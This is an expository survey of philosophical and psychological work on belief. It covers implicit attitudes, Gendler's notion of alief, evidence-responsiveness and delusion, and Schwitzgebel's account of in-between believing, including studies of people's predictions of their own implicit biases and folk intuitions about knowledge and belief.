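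Some answers seem to have been there all along, as when someone who knows German tries to remember the word for "hope" and *Hoffnung* comes to mind. Crane and Farkas contrast this with Sally, who is trying to decide what she really believes about the moral status of animals. She is certain that dairy cows can suffer, but she can't accept that a cow's life matters as much as a person's, and her children like cheese. Sometimes she buys milk from farms that claim to treat their animals well, and sometimes she forgets. After thinking it over, she might conclude that she doesn't believe farm animals matter enough for her to change her habits, or she might equally conclude from the same facts that she does believe it, and become a vegan. Crane and Farkas think there need be no fact about whether she has discovered her belief or made up her mind.

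They compare her conclusion to a scientific model, which simplifies something messy to make sense of it. If they are right, the question "What did I already believe?" sometimes has no answer, and failing to find one is not a flaw in any method of self-knowledge. This is plausible for Sally, whose thoughts and habits suggest different beliefs, but much less plausible for Tom, whose plans all made sense if he believed he had his keys.

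### Can people predict their own automatic responses?

Psychologists have tested self-knowledge by asking people to predict how they will score on the Implicit Association Test, which many researchers had assumed measures something unconscious. In 2014 Adam Hahn and colleagues asked people to predict their results on five of these tests before taking them. Each test compared a different pair of social groups. The researchers examined whether each person could predict which of the tests would show their stronger preferences and which their weaker ones.

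People predicted their scores on tests of implicit attitudes fairly well. *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited* combined 17 exact replications, all of which the original author had run or closely supervised. The average correlation between a person's predictions and their scores was 0.56 after a statistical correction. It was higher in laboratory studies (0.61) than in online studies (0.37).

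A correlation like this does not show that people have direct access to their automatic responses, because someone who knows which groups their society looks down on could guess that their own scores will follow the same pattern. Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn (2022), in *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes*, tested this with gender stereotypes. The 86 participants, nearly all students, rated how strongly they associated ten qualities with women or men. After practising on a short test about cats and dogs, they predicted their scores on five tests, such as one that paired men and women with mathematics and language, and then took them. The average correlation between predictions and scores was 0.63. Shared knowledge explained part of this, but people's own predictions matched their scores better than the predictions of randomly chosen other participants did. The predictions also didn't just restate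 people's opinions. When the researchers used both to estimate the scores, the predictions had a weight of 0.60 and the opinions only 0.07.

Tastes in food vary more from person to person than attitudes to social groups do, so people relying on common knowledge should predict their responses to food less accurately. But Goedderz and Hahn (2024) found in *Awareness and Calibration* that people predicted both with similar accuracy. People were worse at describing how strong their biases were, and tended to call a preference between social groups "mild" when they would have called a similar preference between foods "moderate" or "strong". A person can therefore know which of their biases is the largest and still be surprised by how large it is.

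Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris suspected that people were inferring their responses from what they already knew about themselves and these groups. In *Awareness of Experimentally Created Implicit Attitudes*, they gave 4,448 people new attitudes, so that participants had no such knowledge to draw on. The procedures pushed people's automatic responses in one direction and their stated opinions in the other. In some of the four studies, people's predictions were unrelated to their automatic responses. In the rest, predictions were accurate only for people whose automatic responses and opinions agreed. *Awareness of implicit attitudes reexamined* also used newly created attitudes. It reports an association between predictions and automatic responses of 0.38 for people whose responses and opinions agreed, and 0.11 for those whose responses and opinions conflicted.

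These results are strong evidence that people often infer their automatic responses from their opinions. They are weaker evidence about responses that people have had for years, because an association formed during an experiment may be too faint to notice. Rahmani Azad and colleagues suggest that people may predict their scores by noticing how easily things come to mind, such as whether a male or a female mathematician is easier to imagine. This is much like Nick picturing the spilled salt to provoke a response and then drawing a conclusion from it. His knowledge depends on a feeling that only he has and an inference that anyone could make if he described the feeling.

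## Must a belief respond to evidence?

Gertler takes Nick's dread of spilling salt as a sign that he still believes it is dangerous. But in the philosopher Tamar Gendler's theory, a state like this is an "alief" rather than a belief.

### The glass walkway

*Alief and Belief* (Gendler, 2007) begins with the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway that extends 70 feet from the canyon's rim, thousands of feet above the ground. Soon after it opened, a newspaper reporter saw a woman gripping the glass wall with one hand and a security guard's arm with the other, not daring to move towards the middle. Gendler argues that visitors who walk to the middle must believe that the glass will hold, or they would never step onto it, but that they also *alieve* something like "Not a safe place to be! Get off!!"

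An alief typically combines a representation of something (here, a long drop), a feeling (fear) and a readiness to move (to retreat). Association has linked the three, so they tend to become active together. Like a belief, an alief can be occurrent or dispositional. A person at home in bed has the dispositional alief if she would react this way on the glass. In *Alief in Action (and Reaction)*, Gendler (2008) describes an alief more simply as an innate or habitual tendency to respond to an apparent stimulus in a particular way.

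Gendler thinks the visitor neither doubts that the glass will hold nor has forgotten that it will. Someone who had doubts would feel lucky to have got across, as if after a round of Russian roulette. As evidence against forgetting, Gendler describes borrowing cash from a friend after leaving a wallet at home. While thanking the friend and explaining that the wallet wasn't there, Gendler was rummaging in a bag for it to put the cash in.

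H. H. Price had described a "half-belief" that people drop when it becomes inconvenient. A man who normally steps into a muddy street to avoid walking under a ladder will go under it without qualms if he is about to miss his train. The fear on the walkway is harder to drop. Gendler would cross a glass bridge to save a child, certain that it would hold, but she would still shudder.

Gendler's case for saying that this state is not a belief includes an argument about evidence:

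1. If someone believes something and then learns that it is false, they revise the belief.
2. The visitor has learned that the walkway is not dangerous, but the state that makes her tremble hasn't changed.
3. So that state is not a belief that the walkway is dangerous.

The visitor isn't just imagining danger either. People can imagine almost anything at will, and there is nothing wrong with imagining what they know to be false. But she can't choose to stop trembling, and Gendler thinks something is wrong when a person's aliefs and beliefs conflict.

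An experiment by Paul Rozin and colleagues supports this second point. Participants watched an experimenter pour sugar from a commercial container into two bottles. They labeled one bottle "sucrose, table sugar" and the other "not sodium cyanide, not poison," choosing which bottle got which label. They were reluctant to drink Kool-Aid sweetened from the bottle with the "not sodium cyanide" label. They knew that label was true, so Gendler concludes that the mere mention of cyanide set off the associations.

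### Is there a thought behind the fear?

In *Against Alief*, Eric Mandelbaum presents Gendler with a dilemma. If an alief can contain a proposition, such as *that bottle contains cyanide*, it is hard to tell apart from a belief. Beliefs, like aliefs, come with feelings and prepare people to act. Someone who believed there was a tiger in the bed, for example, would be afraid and ready to flee. But if an alief contains only associated ideas, Mandelbaum argues, it can't explain what people do.

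Mandelbaum argues that the participant's thought must have a structure that ties the danger to the bottle. If the ideas of cyanide, danger and avoidance simply passed through her mind one after another, it would be unclear why she avoids the bottle in particular. In one study, people holding a warm cup of coffee became friendlier in general, not friendlier to the coffee. The argument doesn't seem decisive. A dog that has burnt its nose on a stove avoids the stove and not the whole kitchen, perhaps just because seeing the stove sets off its fear.

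Mandelbaum's other argument is stronger. People will pay extra for a sweater that a celebrity they like has worn, but much less extra if someone has washed it since. Most people have pleasant associations with clean laundry, so adding up associations gives the wrong prediction. People seem to assume unconsciously that something of the celebrity is in the wool, and to infer that washing removes it. Few would admit to believing this, but an assumption that serves as a premise in an inference must be something that can be true or false. Mandelbaum suspects that it is an ordinary belief, though an unconscious one that the person didn't acquire by reasoning. On this view, as on Gertler's, people often hold contradictory beliefs.

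### Can an argument change an automatic response?

In *Attitude, Inference, Association*, Mandelbaum (2014) extended the argument to implicit attitudes, such as those that the Implicit Association Test is meant to measure. He starts from the idea that the only ways to change an association are to present one of the associated things repeatedly without the other, or to pair it with something of the opposite value. If ten o'clock makes someone think of beer, telling them that it shouldn't will not break the association. So if a good argument changes an implicit attitude, that attitude is not just an association.

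Gawronski and colleagues tested this in 2005 using the principle that the enemy of my enemy is my friend. Participants saw a photograph of a stranger with statements that were either all favourable or all unfavourable, so they came to like or dislike the person. They then saw a second stranger and learned whether the first liked or disliked the second. After six such pairs, they took a priming test, which measures how a glimpse of a face affects the response to whatever follows it.

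| First stranger | Attitude to the second stranger | Prediction from adding associations | Participants' automatic evaluation of the second stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeable | Likes them | Positive | Positive |
| Unlikeable | Dislikes them | Negative | Positive |
| Unlikeable | Likes them | Roughly neutral | Negative |

The second row matters most because two negatives produced a positive. Weakening an association could make the second stranger seem less bad, but it would not make them seem good.

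In 2009 Briñol and colleagues varied the quality of an argument. One group read strong arguments for hiring more Black professors at their university, such as that it would reduce class sizes by a quarter, while another read weak ones, such as that it would make the university look trendy. Both texts mentioned Black professors equally often and in a favourable light. The group that read the strong arguments then scored more favourably towards Black people on an Implicit Association Test. A similar experiment compared the claim that vegetables contain more vitamins than most supplements with the claim that vegetables look colourful on plates at weddings. Again, only the strong arguments changed people's scores.

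An associationist could answer that the strong argument also works through associations, because readers have favourable thoughts of their own while reading it, and each thought pairs vegetables with something good. So readers may have made more pairings in their minds while reading the strong argument, even though the texts contained the same number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Alex Madva's argument that associative states can form and change rapidly, so speed alone doesn't show that people are reasoning. Even clear evidence that reasoning changes implicit bias might not establish Mandelbaum's view. Byrd (2019) argues in *What we can and can't infer about implicit bias from debiasing experiments* that such evidence would count against both the associative view and its recent rival.

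Mandelbaum also cites a 2001 experiment in which Sechrist and Stangor told White students that most of their peers either shared or rejected their views about Black people. Each student then went into a waiting room where a Black person working for the experimenters was sitting. When students thought their peers agreed with them, prejudiced students sat further away and unprejudiced students sat closer. People can choose a chair deliberately, so this result alone is weak evidence about automatic responses. But a test of how quickly people recognised words produced the same pattern. Prejudiced students who thought their peers agreed with them recognised stereotypical words faster after a reference to Black people.

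### Responding in patches

Neil Levy agrees with Mandelbaum that implicit attitudes are more than associations, but denies that they are beliefs. In *Implicit attitudes and moral responsibility*, Levy calls them "patchy endorsements". They represent something as true, but they enter into only some of the inferences that a belief would and respond to only some kinds of evidence. They may also respond to things that aren't evidence.

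Levy's *Am I A Racist?* illustrates these patches with three experiments. In 2006 Gregg, Seibt and Banaji told people about two unfamiliar groups, one of which did mostly good things and the other mostly bad things. They then told some participants that the descriptions had been swapped by mistake. This reversed the opinions those participants stated, but not their implicit attitudes. Also in 2006, Han and colleagues taught children facts about a Pokémon character and showed them a video in which other children contradicted those facts. The children rejected what the others said, but it changed their implicit attitudes anyway. The third experiment is the one with the bottle labelled "not poison". Levy thinks that the automatic process ignored the word "not", and that a state that doesn't respond to negation can't play much of a part in reasoning.

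It is unclear why people could infer that an enemy's enemy is a friend but could not swap their evaluations of two groups. Perhaps information shapes an evaluation more easily while it is forming than it corrects an existing one. Gawronski's participants were forming an opinion of someone new, while Gregg's had to undo what they had just learned. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the people who read about vegetables had been eating them for years.

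Levy's view explains the mixed results better than treating implicit attitudes as mere associations or as ordinary beliefs. But it requires a clear gap between the least responsive beliefs and the most responsive implicit attitudes. Stammers's *A Patchier Picture Still* argues that there is no such gap, since many implicit attitudes respond to evidence and some ordinary beliefs respond less than those attitudes do.

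### Beliefs that resist evidence

People can hold on to considered opinions despite evidence against them. Mandelbaum cites a 1979 experiment in which people became more confident in their views after seeing mixed evidence about them, and a 1950s study of a doomsday cult whose members believed more strongly after the predicted day had passed. Gendler's first premise is untrue if it means that people always revise a belief when they have learned enough to see that it is false. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* concludes that sensitivity to evidence is a poor test of belief, and recommends an account based on action instead.

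Levy thinks such examples make people seem more stubborn than they are. A single decisive fact can make someone drop a belief at once. Many people also accept unwelcome conclusions, including that they will die.

Helton, in *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It*, proposes a weaker requirement. People may often fail to follow the evidence against their beliefs, but they must be *able* to follow it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

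1. If someone believes something and has strong evidence against it, which nothing else they know outweighs or undermines, then rationality requires them to revise the belief.
2. Rationality can require someone to revise a mental state only if they are able to, given the psychological mechanisms and skills they already have.
3. So anyone in this position is able to revise the belief.

The second step is a version of the principle that "ought" implies "can". If a man can't read Mandarin, seeing a Mandarin text that proves him wrong doesn't oblige him to change his mind, even if he could take lessons. The ability to change one's mind need not be voluntary, just as people can recognise a friend's voice without choosing to. Helton's view is therefore compatible with the claim that nobody can believe at will.

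Suppose a woman is so fond of her friend that she can't accept, despite conclusive evidence, that the friend stole from her. Helton counts her view that the friend is innocent as a belief, as long as she would revise it if her affection faded. Her affection is a mental state that interferes with her ability to weigh evidence but doesn't remove it.

The hardest case for Helton is Sheryl, who learns that her local farmers' market is on Fridays. A small brain lesion then leaves her unable to revise this one opinion but doesn't otherwise affect her mind. The market moves to Sundays. Sheryl sees the flyers, hears about the move from friends and even comes across the Sunday market, but she still goes to the old spot every Friday with her bags and shopping list. Helton concludes that Sheryl no longer believes that the market is on Fridays.

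Most people would say that Sheryl does believe the market is on Fridays. Helton replies that none of the usual signs guarantees belief. A self-deceived husband can sincerely assert what he doesn't believe, a person pretending to be an elephant acts on the pretence, and a student can draw conclusions from a supposition. But Sheryl isn't deceiving herself, pretending or supposing when she asserts that the market is on Fridays, acts on it, reasons from it and plans her week around it. It seems more natural to reject the second step of Helton's argument and say that her belief is defective because she can't correct it. Helton would answer that it might be better if she revised it, but that nobody can require the impossible. Still, few real people are like Sheryl, so the weaker requirement could be true of nearly all the beliefs people have.

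### When something blocks the ability

A glass wrapped in thick padding is still fragile, although it won't break when someone drops it. Philosophers say that the padding *masks* its fragility. Helton uses this comparison in an earlier draft, *The Revisability View of Belief*, to explain how a belief can be revisable yet survive strong evidence against it. In *Why Think that Belief is Evidence-Responsive?*, the philosopher Carolina Flores similarly holds that anyone who believes something necessarily has the capacity to respond to evidence about it by rationally updating the belief. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the wish to protect one's self-image is one thing that might mask this capacity.

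This reply could protect the theory from any counterexample unless we can test for masks. Sometimes we can, by removing the mask. Helton describes a 2012 study by Schwind and colleagues about whether healthy people should use drugs to improve their mental, artistic or athletic abilities. Participants saw short descriptions of eight arguments, four on each side, and chose one to read. Most chose an argument they already agreed with, and their views hardly changed. When the researchers encouraged participants to read an argument for the other side, the participants moderated their views. They had been able to respond to evidence all along, but had avoided it. A similar test is harder to run on a mother who insists that her child is not a thief, because nobody can simply remove her love for the child.

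Delusions are a harder test. Suppose that a man is convinced that an impostor has replaced his wife. Her fingerprints don't persuade him, and he invents a strange explanation for why they match. The following three claims can't all be true:

- Beliefs necessarily respond to evidence.
- Delusions don't respond to evidence.
- Delusions are beliefs.

Lisa Bortolotti argues that delusions are beliefs even though they don't respond to evidence, so responding to evidence isn't essential to belief. Others hold that it is essential and conclude that delusions must be some other kind of state. *Delusional Evidence-Responsiveness* (Flores 2021) challenges the assumption, shared by both sides, that delusions don't respond to evidence. For Flores, a belief must be responsive in the sense that the believer has the capacity to respond to evidence. If patients have this capacity but something is masking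 it, their delusions can still be beliefs.

This may be right about some patients and wrong about others. If a man gave up his delusion when he was calmer and someone took him through the evidence again, that would suggest he had the capacity before. If he gave it up only because a drug had changed how his mind worked, it would be unclear whether the drug had unmasked the capacity or restored it after he had lost it. Bortolotti's position doesn't depend on the answer, and it fits what most people would say about Sheryl.

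Neil Van Leeuwen takes the opposite approach to religion. He separates factual belief from what he calls "religious credence", an attitude less tied to evidence. (In other contexts, "credence" just means a degree of belief.) On this view, a man who says that God hears his prayers need not have the same attitude to that claim as to the claim that his car is in the garage. Van Leeuwen argues similarly about some political convictions. In a related case, Helton's draft concludes that if a person makes a leap of faith and no evidence could ever shift their conviction, the conviction is not a belief.

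But many religious people don't fit that description. Some lose their faith because they conclude that a good God would not allow so much suffering, which is a response to reasons. Others are devoted to their church and would feel guilty about doubting, so loyalty may be masking their ability to respond to evidence. Resistance to evidence doesn't by itself show that religious conviction is a separate kind of attitude.

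### Is responding to evidence what separates belief from habit?

If belief requires only an ability to respond to evidence, the argument about the walkway no longer works as it stands. The visitor may keep trembling after she learns that the glass is safe, but her fear fails this requirement only if evidence could never change it. Gendler accepts that people may get used to the walkway and stop hesitating, and attributes this to new associations. But every safe crossing is both another repetition and more evidence that the glass will hold, so the change doesn't show whether repetition or evidence caused it.

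There are other reasons to deny that the visitor believes the walkway is dangerous. She would bet that it is safe, and she doesn't draw the conclusions that someone who thought it dangerous would draw, such as that she should call other people back. Sheryl does reason and act on her opinion. Both states persist in the face of evidence, but Sheryl's controls more of her thought and action. The answer may also differ between visitors. Albahari (2014) suggests that someone with a phobia of heights may need a different account from someone who merely hesitates.

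Deliberation does not always follow the evidence, and habit sometimes does. The people who chose arguments about drugs that suited their views were deliberating, and they barely changed their minds. Gawronski's participants automatically warmed to a stranger because someone unpleasant disliked that stranger. Gregg's experiment shows a more modest difference, since the same correction changed what people said about the two groups but not their automatic responses.

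An observer therefore can't call a response mere habit just because it is fast and unintended, or because it survives one correction. A better test is to change the evidence while keeping repetition constant, as Briñol tried to do by mentioning Black professors equally often in strong and weak arguments. Repetition alone can't explain a response that changes under this test, though a person whose response stays the same may still have been able to revise it under other conditions.

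## What does a person believe when words and habits disagree?

The visitor who trembles on the glass walkway departs from her considered judgement in one narrow way, but other people do so across much of their lives. Eric Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010) gives the example of Juliet, a White American philosophy professor who has studied the research on race and intelligence and is convinced that all races are equally intelligent. She argues for this often, sincerely and well. Yet on the first day of term some students look brighter to her than others, and the Black students never do. An insightful comment surprises her more when it comes from a Black student than from a White or Asian one. Her bias affects her grading, and when she helps to hire an office manager, she needs more evidence to be convinced that a Black applicant is intelligent. Juliet may know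 all this about herself and try to change, but she can't be on guard all the time.

In Ryle's terms, she has most of the theoretical side of the belief that the races are equally intelligent but lacks much of the practical side. Philosophers disagree about what she believes.

### Siding with her judgement or with her conduct

One answer is that Juliet believes what she judges to be true. Schwitzgebel attributes this view to Aaron Zimmerman and Gendler, who both tie belief to the part of the mind that responds to evidence and argument. Juliet's opinion would presumably change if the research did, whereas her reactions, which Gendler would call aliefs, persist whatever she reads. Zimmerman also argues that if Juliet believed Black people were less intelligent, it would make sense to call her ignorant or to try to persuade her. But she already knows the research and accepts the arguments.

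Schwitzgebel replies that this exaggerates the difference. Someone who starts parking in a new place may walk towards it that same evening without thinking, while many liberals would be slow to change their minds about racial equality if good evidence against it appeared. We might also praise Juliet for assessing the evidence well, but not for her deep egalitarian convictions. A harder point to answer is that Juliet's bias shows in her conscious judgements as well as in her feelings. When she looks at an application, she judges that the applicant is not very bright. If belief follows judgement, these judgements should also count towards what she believes.

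David Hunter takes the opposite view of at least some such cases. He holds that believing something means being disposed to act and react in ways that would further one's plans if it were true. People can then have "alienated" beliefs, which they consider false, just as a smoker can want a cigarette while rejecting the desire. A practical reason to favor this view is that Juliet seldom debates race but meets students, colleagues and cashiers every day, and what matters to them is how she will treat them. Schwitzgebel would choose this view if he had to pick one of the two.

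But it would be odd to say, "I believe that Black people are less intelligent, and that belief is false." Schwitzgebel takes this oddness as a sign that Hunter's view leaves something out. Arguing and weighing evidence are also actions, and someone who rejects a claim whenever she considers it is, to that extent, not treating the world as if the claim were true. So Juliet only partly fits Hunter's definition.

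### Two beliefs, or two kinds of state

Gertler thought that Nick, who rejects the superstition about salt but dreads spilling it, has contradictory beliefs. One could say the same of Juliet, on the grounds that either half of her behaviour would be enough to attribute a belief if we knew nothing about the other half. Schwitzgebel objects that "she believes both" is confusing until we add in which respects she acts like someone who believes each, and tells us nothing more once we have. On his theory, nobody can fully believe both a proposition and its negation, but he concedes that using this as an objection risks begging the question.

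Juliet's two attitudes might instead be states of different kinds. Daniel Dennett's *Brainstorms* (1978) distinguishes belief, which broadly informs what a person does, from "opinion", which is mainly verbal. Keith Frankish's *Mind and Supermind* (2004) calls the two levels "basic belief" and "superbelief". Basic beliefs appear in automatic actions and depend on structures we share with other animals, while superbeliefs appear in conscious, controlled thought. On either theory, Juliet could have the opinion (or superbelief) that the races are equal and the belief (or basic belief) that they are not. This would explain how a dog can have beliefs without opinions, and why changing someone's opinion may not change their conduct.

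Schwitzgebel objects that people's dispositions don't divide neatly into two levels. Juliet's egalitarianism shows in her gut reactions as well as her opinions, since openly racist remarks shock her, and some of her thoughts are biased, not just her reactions. Psychologists find evidence that a fast, automatic process and a slow, deliberate one sometimes work side by side, but in the standard models either process can produce a judgement. A two-level theory therefore has to explain why both her egalitarianism and her bias appear at both levels.

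### Shifting beliefs and separate fragments

A simpler case is Ben, who reads an email saying that the bridge he drives over to work will be closed for a month. He heads for the bridge anyway on each of the next two mornings. Darrell Rowbottom suggests that in some cases like this a person's confidence changes with the context. On this view, Ben is confident that the bridge is closed when he reads the email, but much less confident once he is on the road.

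This seems natural for Ben but not for Juliet. If her belief shifts, it is unclear what she believes while she is mowing the lawn and not thinking about race. She can also show both attitudes at once, for example by agreeing with the conclusion of a Black student's essay in defence of racial equality while giving the essay too low a mark.

According to a related theory, fragmentation, people have several partial stores of beliefs, or fragments, rather than a single store that guides everything they do. Each fragment is roughly consistent, and different situations activate different ones. David Lewis gave a well-known example in "Logic for Equivocators" (1982). He used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These can't all be true, but Lewis didn't notice the conflict because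 he relied on different fragments in different situations. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo propose describing such a person by listing what information is available for which purposes. Ben's information about the bridge might be available for answering his wife's questions but not for steering while he listens to music.

Fragmentation can explain the lawn case, because Juliet keeps both fragments while neither is active. The essay case is harder to explain, since both fragments would have to be active together, one as she assesses the conclusion and the other as she assesses the student. Schwitzgebel also asks how the parts of a divided mind would communicate and how much they would duplicate each other. Juliet recognises the same students and classroom whichever fragment is active, so the fragments would have to share most of her beliefs.

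The theory also needs a way to identify fragments without positing a new one whenever behaviour changes. In Ben's case, one possible test is to put a sign at the junction where he should turn. If he has the information but is not using it, the sign ought to activate it and change his route. It is less clear what a reminder would do for Juliet, who may already be thinking about her bias while she grades.

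### Dispositional stereotypes

Schwitzgebel himself thinks Juliet is in between, so it isn't quite right to say either that she believes the races are equally intelligent or that she doesn't. This follows from the theory in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, which is based on stereotypes, or clusters of properties that people associate with something. The stereotypical tiger has stripes and four legs, though a tiger with three legs is still a tiger. In a dispositional stereotype, the properties are dispositions. The stereotype of a hot-tempered person, for example, includes getting angry at minor provocations and cooling off slowly after a fight. Schwitzgebel argues that being hot-tempered is just matching this stereotype, and that believing something is just matching the stereotype for that belief.

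Suppose Joe believes that there is beer in his fridge. The stereotype for this belief includes dispositions of three kinds:

- **Behavioural:** he will go to the fridge if he wants a beer, and offer one to a thirsty guest.
- **Phenomenal**, meaning that they concern conscious experience: he will feel surprised if he opens the fridge and finds no beer.
- **Cognitive:** he will conclude that there is beer in the house.

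None of these dispositions is necessary or sufficient for the belief. The more of them Joe has, and the more central they are to the stereotype, the more appropriate it is to say that he believes there is beer in the fridge.

Some departures from the stereotype don't count against the belief. If Joe believes there is beer in his fridge but is stingy, he may tell his guest that he has none, but he will behave as expected once the guest has gone. Schwitzgebel calls his stinginess an excusing condition. Other departures make it unclear whether the person has the belief. For example, Joe may know that his fridge is full of Budweiser but not think that Budweiser is a type of beer.

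A person can have some of the dispositions that make up a belief without the others, so in-between cases are bound to arise. Juliet's feelings, her grading and her judgements about individuals all depart from what she says she believes, and no trait like stinginess excuses this. Someone trembling on the glass walkway departs from their stated belief in far fewer ways, and Schwitzgebel agrees with Gendler that this person still believes the floor will hold.

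Being in between is also different from being unsure. Someone who was only 60% confident that the races are equally intelligent would hesitate in a debate, and Juliet doesn't. Schwitzgebel compares her to Villia, who is scrupulously honest except about her dating life. It would be inaccurate to say simply that Villia is honest or that she isn't, though either answer may do for a particular purpose. Similarly, it would be fair to tell someone organising a debate that Juliet believes in racial equality, and to tell a Black student considering her class that she doesn't.

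### What the stereotype may leave out

Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that representationalism explains these cases better because the cases have different causes. Suppose that twenty years after knowing a friend called Konstantin, you can pick out his name from a list but not recall it unaided. The name is still in your memory, but you have trouble accessing it. Moore and Botterill take this distinction between storage and access from Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum. Antonio, who feels sure in church that there is a higher power but doesn't defend religion in debates, has contradictory beliefs that different settings bring out. Ben may have an old belief about the best route that still controls his driving, or he may fall back on habit because he is too tired to access the new information. If we say only that each person partly matches a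 stereotype, we miss these differences.

This is an advantage, since someone who wants to help Konstantin's friend or Ben needs to know what has gone wrong. But the explanation works less well for Juliet. Moore and Botterill discuss another version of her, who says that all races are equally beautiful but responds more favourably to images of conventional White beauty. They suggest that she has an egalitarian belief and a separate unconscious state that affects her physiological responses. The professor's bias is different because it includes conscious judgements about how intelligent people are.

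The two sides also agree on something. Moore and Botterill accept that there may be no clear answer to what a person "really" believes, since a representation may guide only some of what the person does. In his 2010 paper, Schwitzgebel allows that representationalists can say this, and blames the metaphor of a belief box for suggesting otherwise. They still disagree about whether a hidden representation makes someone a believer or only causes the dispositions that do.

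Moore and Botterill's other objection extends Chisholm's point that beliefs lead to action only together with other beliefs and desires. They infer that most beliefs have no typical effects of their own. Someone who believes that it is 6.30 a.m. may leap out of bed or go back to sleep, depending on whether they have a train to catch. The belief that Napoleon died on St Helena leads to little, except perhaps saying so when asked. Moore and Botterill say that Schwitzgebel's approach is like defining the distance between two places by how long the journey takes by various means of transport.

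Schwitzgebel can reply that the stereotype covers more than action. Someone who believes that Napoleon died on St Helena would be surprised to read that he died in Paris, and would conclude that he didn't die in France, whatever they wanted. But these reactions depend on other beliefs, such as the belief that St Helena is not in France. The objection therefore has some force against the claim that believing is nothing more than matching a stereotype. It has much less force against using the stereotype to decide whether to attribute a belief, because that requires only a rough match in ordinary circumstances.

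### Should "belief" follow endorsement or conduct?

If the facts about people like Juliet don't settle how to use the word "belief", we can ask which use would serve us best. Schwitzgebel (2017), in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, contrasts two policies. Under intellectualism, sincerely endorsing a proposition is enough, or nearly enough, for believing it. (The "intellectualist legend" that Ryle attacked is a different view, about intelligent action.) Under pragmatism, a person must also live accordingly.

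Intellectualism fits the way we usually report our own beliefs. Juliet would say yes if asked whether she believes that the races are equally intelligent, and answering "it's complicated" would mislead most people about her opinion. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* identifies another motive for the view, the thought that beliefs are intelligent states and that only states involved in language and conscious thought are intelligent enough. Ryle's example of a mountaineer who tests each foothold without stopping to theorise is a reason to doubt the second claim.

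Schwitzgebel's main example is Daniel, a graduate student who insists that low-wage workers deserve as much respect as well-paid professionals. He tips generously and argues with his uncle about the issue. But he is condescending when he tries to be nice to the man clearing tables at a diner. He also listens more respectfully to well-dressed people and is more likely to step aside for them in a hallway. Schwitzgebel argues that philosophers should reserve a term as central as "belief" for what matters most in this area. He thinks that is how people act and react in general, not just what they endorse.

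If sincere endorsement is enough for belief, Daniel can use the transparency method to credit himself with an admirable belief in equal respect without considering how he treats people. Schwitzgebel thinks this encourages "noxiously comfortable" opinions of ourselves. On the pragmatic view, Daniel has to look at his conduct before he can say what he believes.

Schwitzgebel considers several objections to pragmatism. Daniel might get defensive if people deny that he fully believes what he says, and be more open if they grant that he believes it but say he doesn't always act on it. Pragmatism might also make Daniel more comfortable, since he could decide that his behaviour matches his real, half-hearted belief and so needs no correction. Or philosophers could keep "belief" for endorsement and draw attention to conduct in some other way, as Gendler does with "alief". Schwitzgebel doesn't object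 to this in principle, but guesses that it would do less to change what philosophers pay attention to.

The argument depends on this guess and others like it. Schwitzgebel calls the claim about self-examination an empirical conjecture, and evidence about how to confront prejudiced people doesn't clearly favour either policy. An intellectualist can also ask Daniel an equally uncomfortable question, whether he lives up to his beliefs, where "beliefs" has to mean what he endorses.

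Both policies assume the word "belief" is worth keeping. Jenson (2015), in *The Belief Illusion*, argues that cognitive scientists should drop it, though the rest of us need not. Scientists became convinced that molecules exist partly because thirteen ways of calculating how many there are in a given amount of a substance gave nearly the same answer. Jenson contrasts this with belief, where what people say and what they do often suggest very different things. He thinks that when independent ways of detecting something disagree so widely, and nobody can explain the disagreement away, we have reason to think it doesn't exist. The argument would be stronger if words and conduct usually disagreed. But someone who says a class starts at two usually turns up at two, and conflicts like Juliet's stand out because words and conduct so often agree.

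### How do people attribute beliefs?

Philosophers usually assume that nobody can know something without believing it. Ben seems to be a counterexample. His wife might complain, "You know the bridge is closed", but it is less natural to say that he believes it while he is driving towards it. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, put this case and four others to passers-by at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Each participant read one story and said either whether the character knew something or whether the character believed it. Thirty people answered each version.

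| Story | "Knows" | "Believes" |
|---|---|---|
| Kate panics in an exam and thinks she is only guessing when she gives the right date for Queen Elizabeth's death | 87% | 37% |
| Ben, absorbed in music, drives towards a bridge that he has read is closed | 67% | 50% |
| Juliet has seen that student athletes do as well as others but treats them as less intelligent | 63% | 23% |
| Jamie, after watching a horror film, shouts at a friend not to turn on a tap in case aliens fly out | 83% | 30% |
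| Tim angrily dismisses abundant evidence that his wife is having an affair | 87% | 67% |

Overall, 77% said the character knew and 41% said the character believed. The differences for Ben and Tim were too small to be statistically significant on their own. In this version of Juliet's story, her prejudice is against athletes. Only 7 of 30 people said she believed athletes were as capable as other students, although she openly says they are.

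That result favours conduct over endorsement, but the sample was small and the story describes Juliet's behaviour at length. The questionnaire also offered only "yes" and "no", so when half the participants say that Ben believes the bridge is closed and half say he doesn't, we can't tell whether any of them would call him an in-between case.

Murray, Sytsma and Livengood (2012), in *God Knows (But does God Believe?)*, report four more studies and conclude that philosophers shouldn't simply assume that knowledge requires belief. Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge entails dispositional belief*, defend that assumption. They argue that Kate, the student in the exam, has a dispositional belief about the date, and they report that people's answers fit this when they are asked specifically about dispositional belief. Participants who denied that Kate believed the date may have meant only that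 it wasn't in her mind, or that she had no confidence in it.

"Believe" may also be ambiguous in another way. Buckwalter, Rose and Turri (2015), in *Belief through Thick and Thin*, propose that people use two concepts of belief. Stewart has seen and understood the evidence in his physics class that the earth revolves around the sun, but he has always accepted what his parents taught him. He has at least a thin belief that the earth revolves around the sun, because on some level he accepts that this is true. A thick belief requires more. Perhaps knowledge requires only thin belief, while a question about whether Juliet "believes" something makes people think of thick belief. If so, most of them could say that she knows it but doesn't believe it, and this wouldn't contradict the usual assumption that knowledge requires belief.

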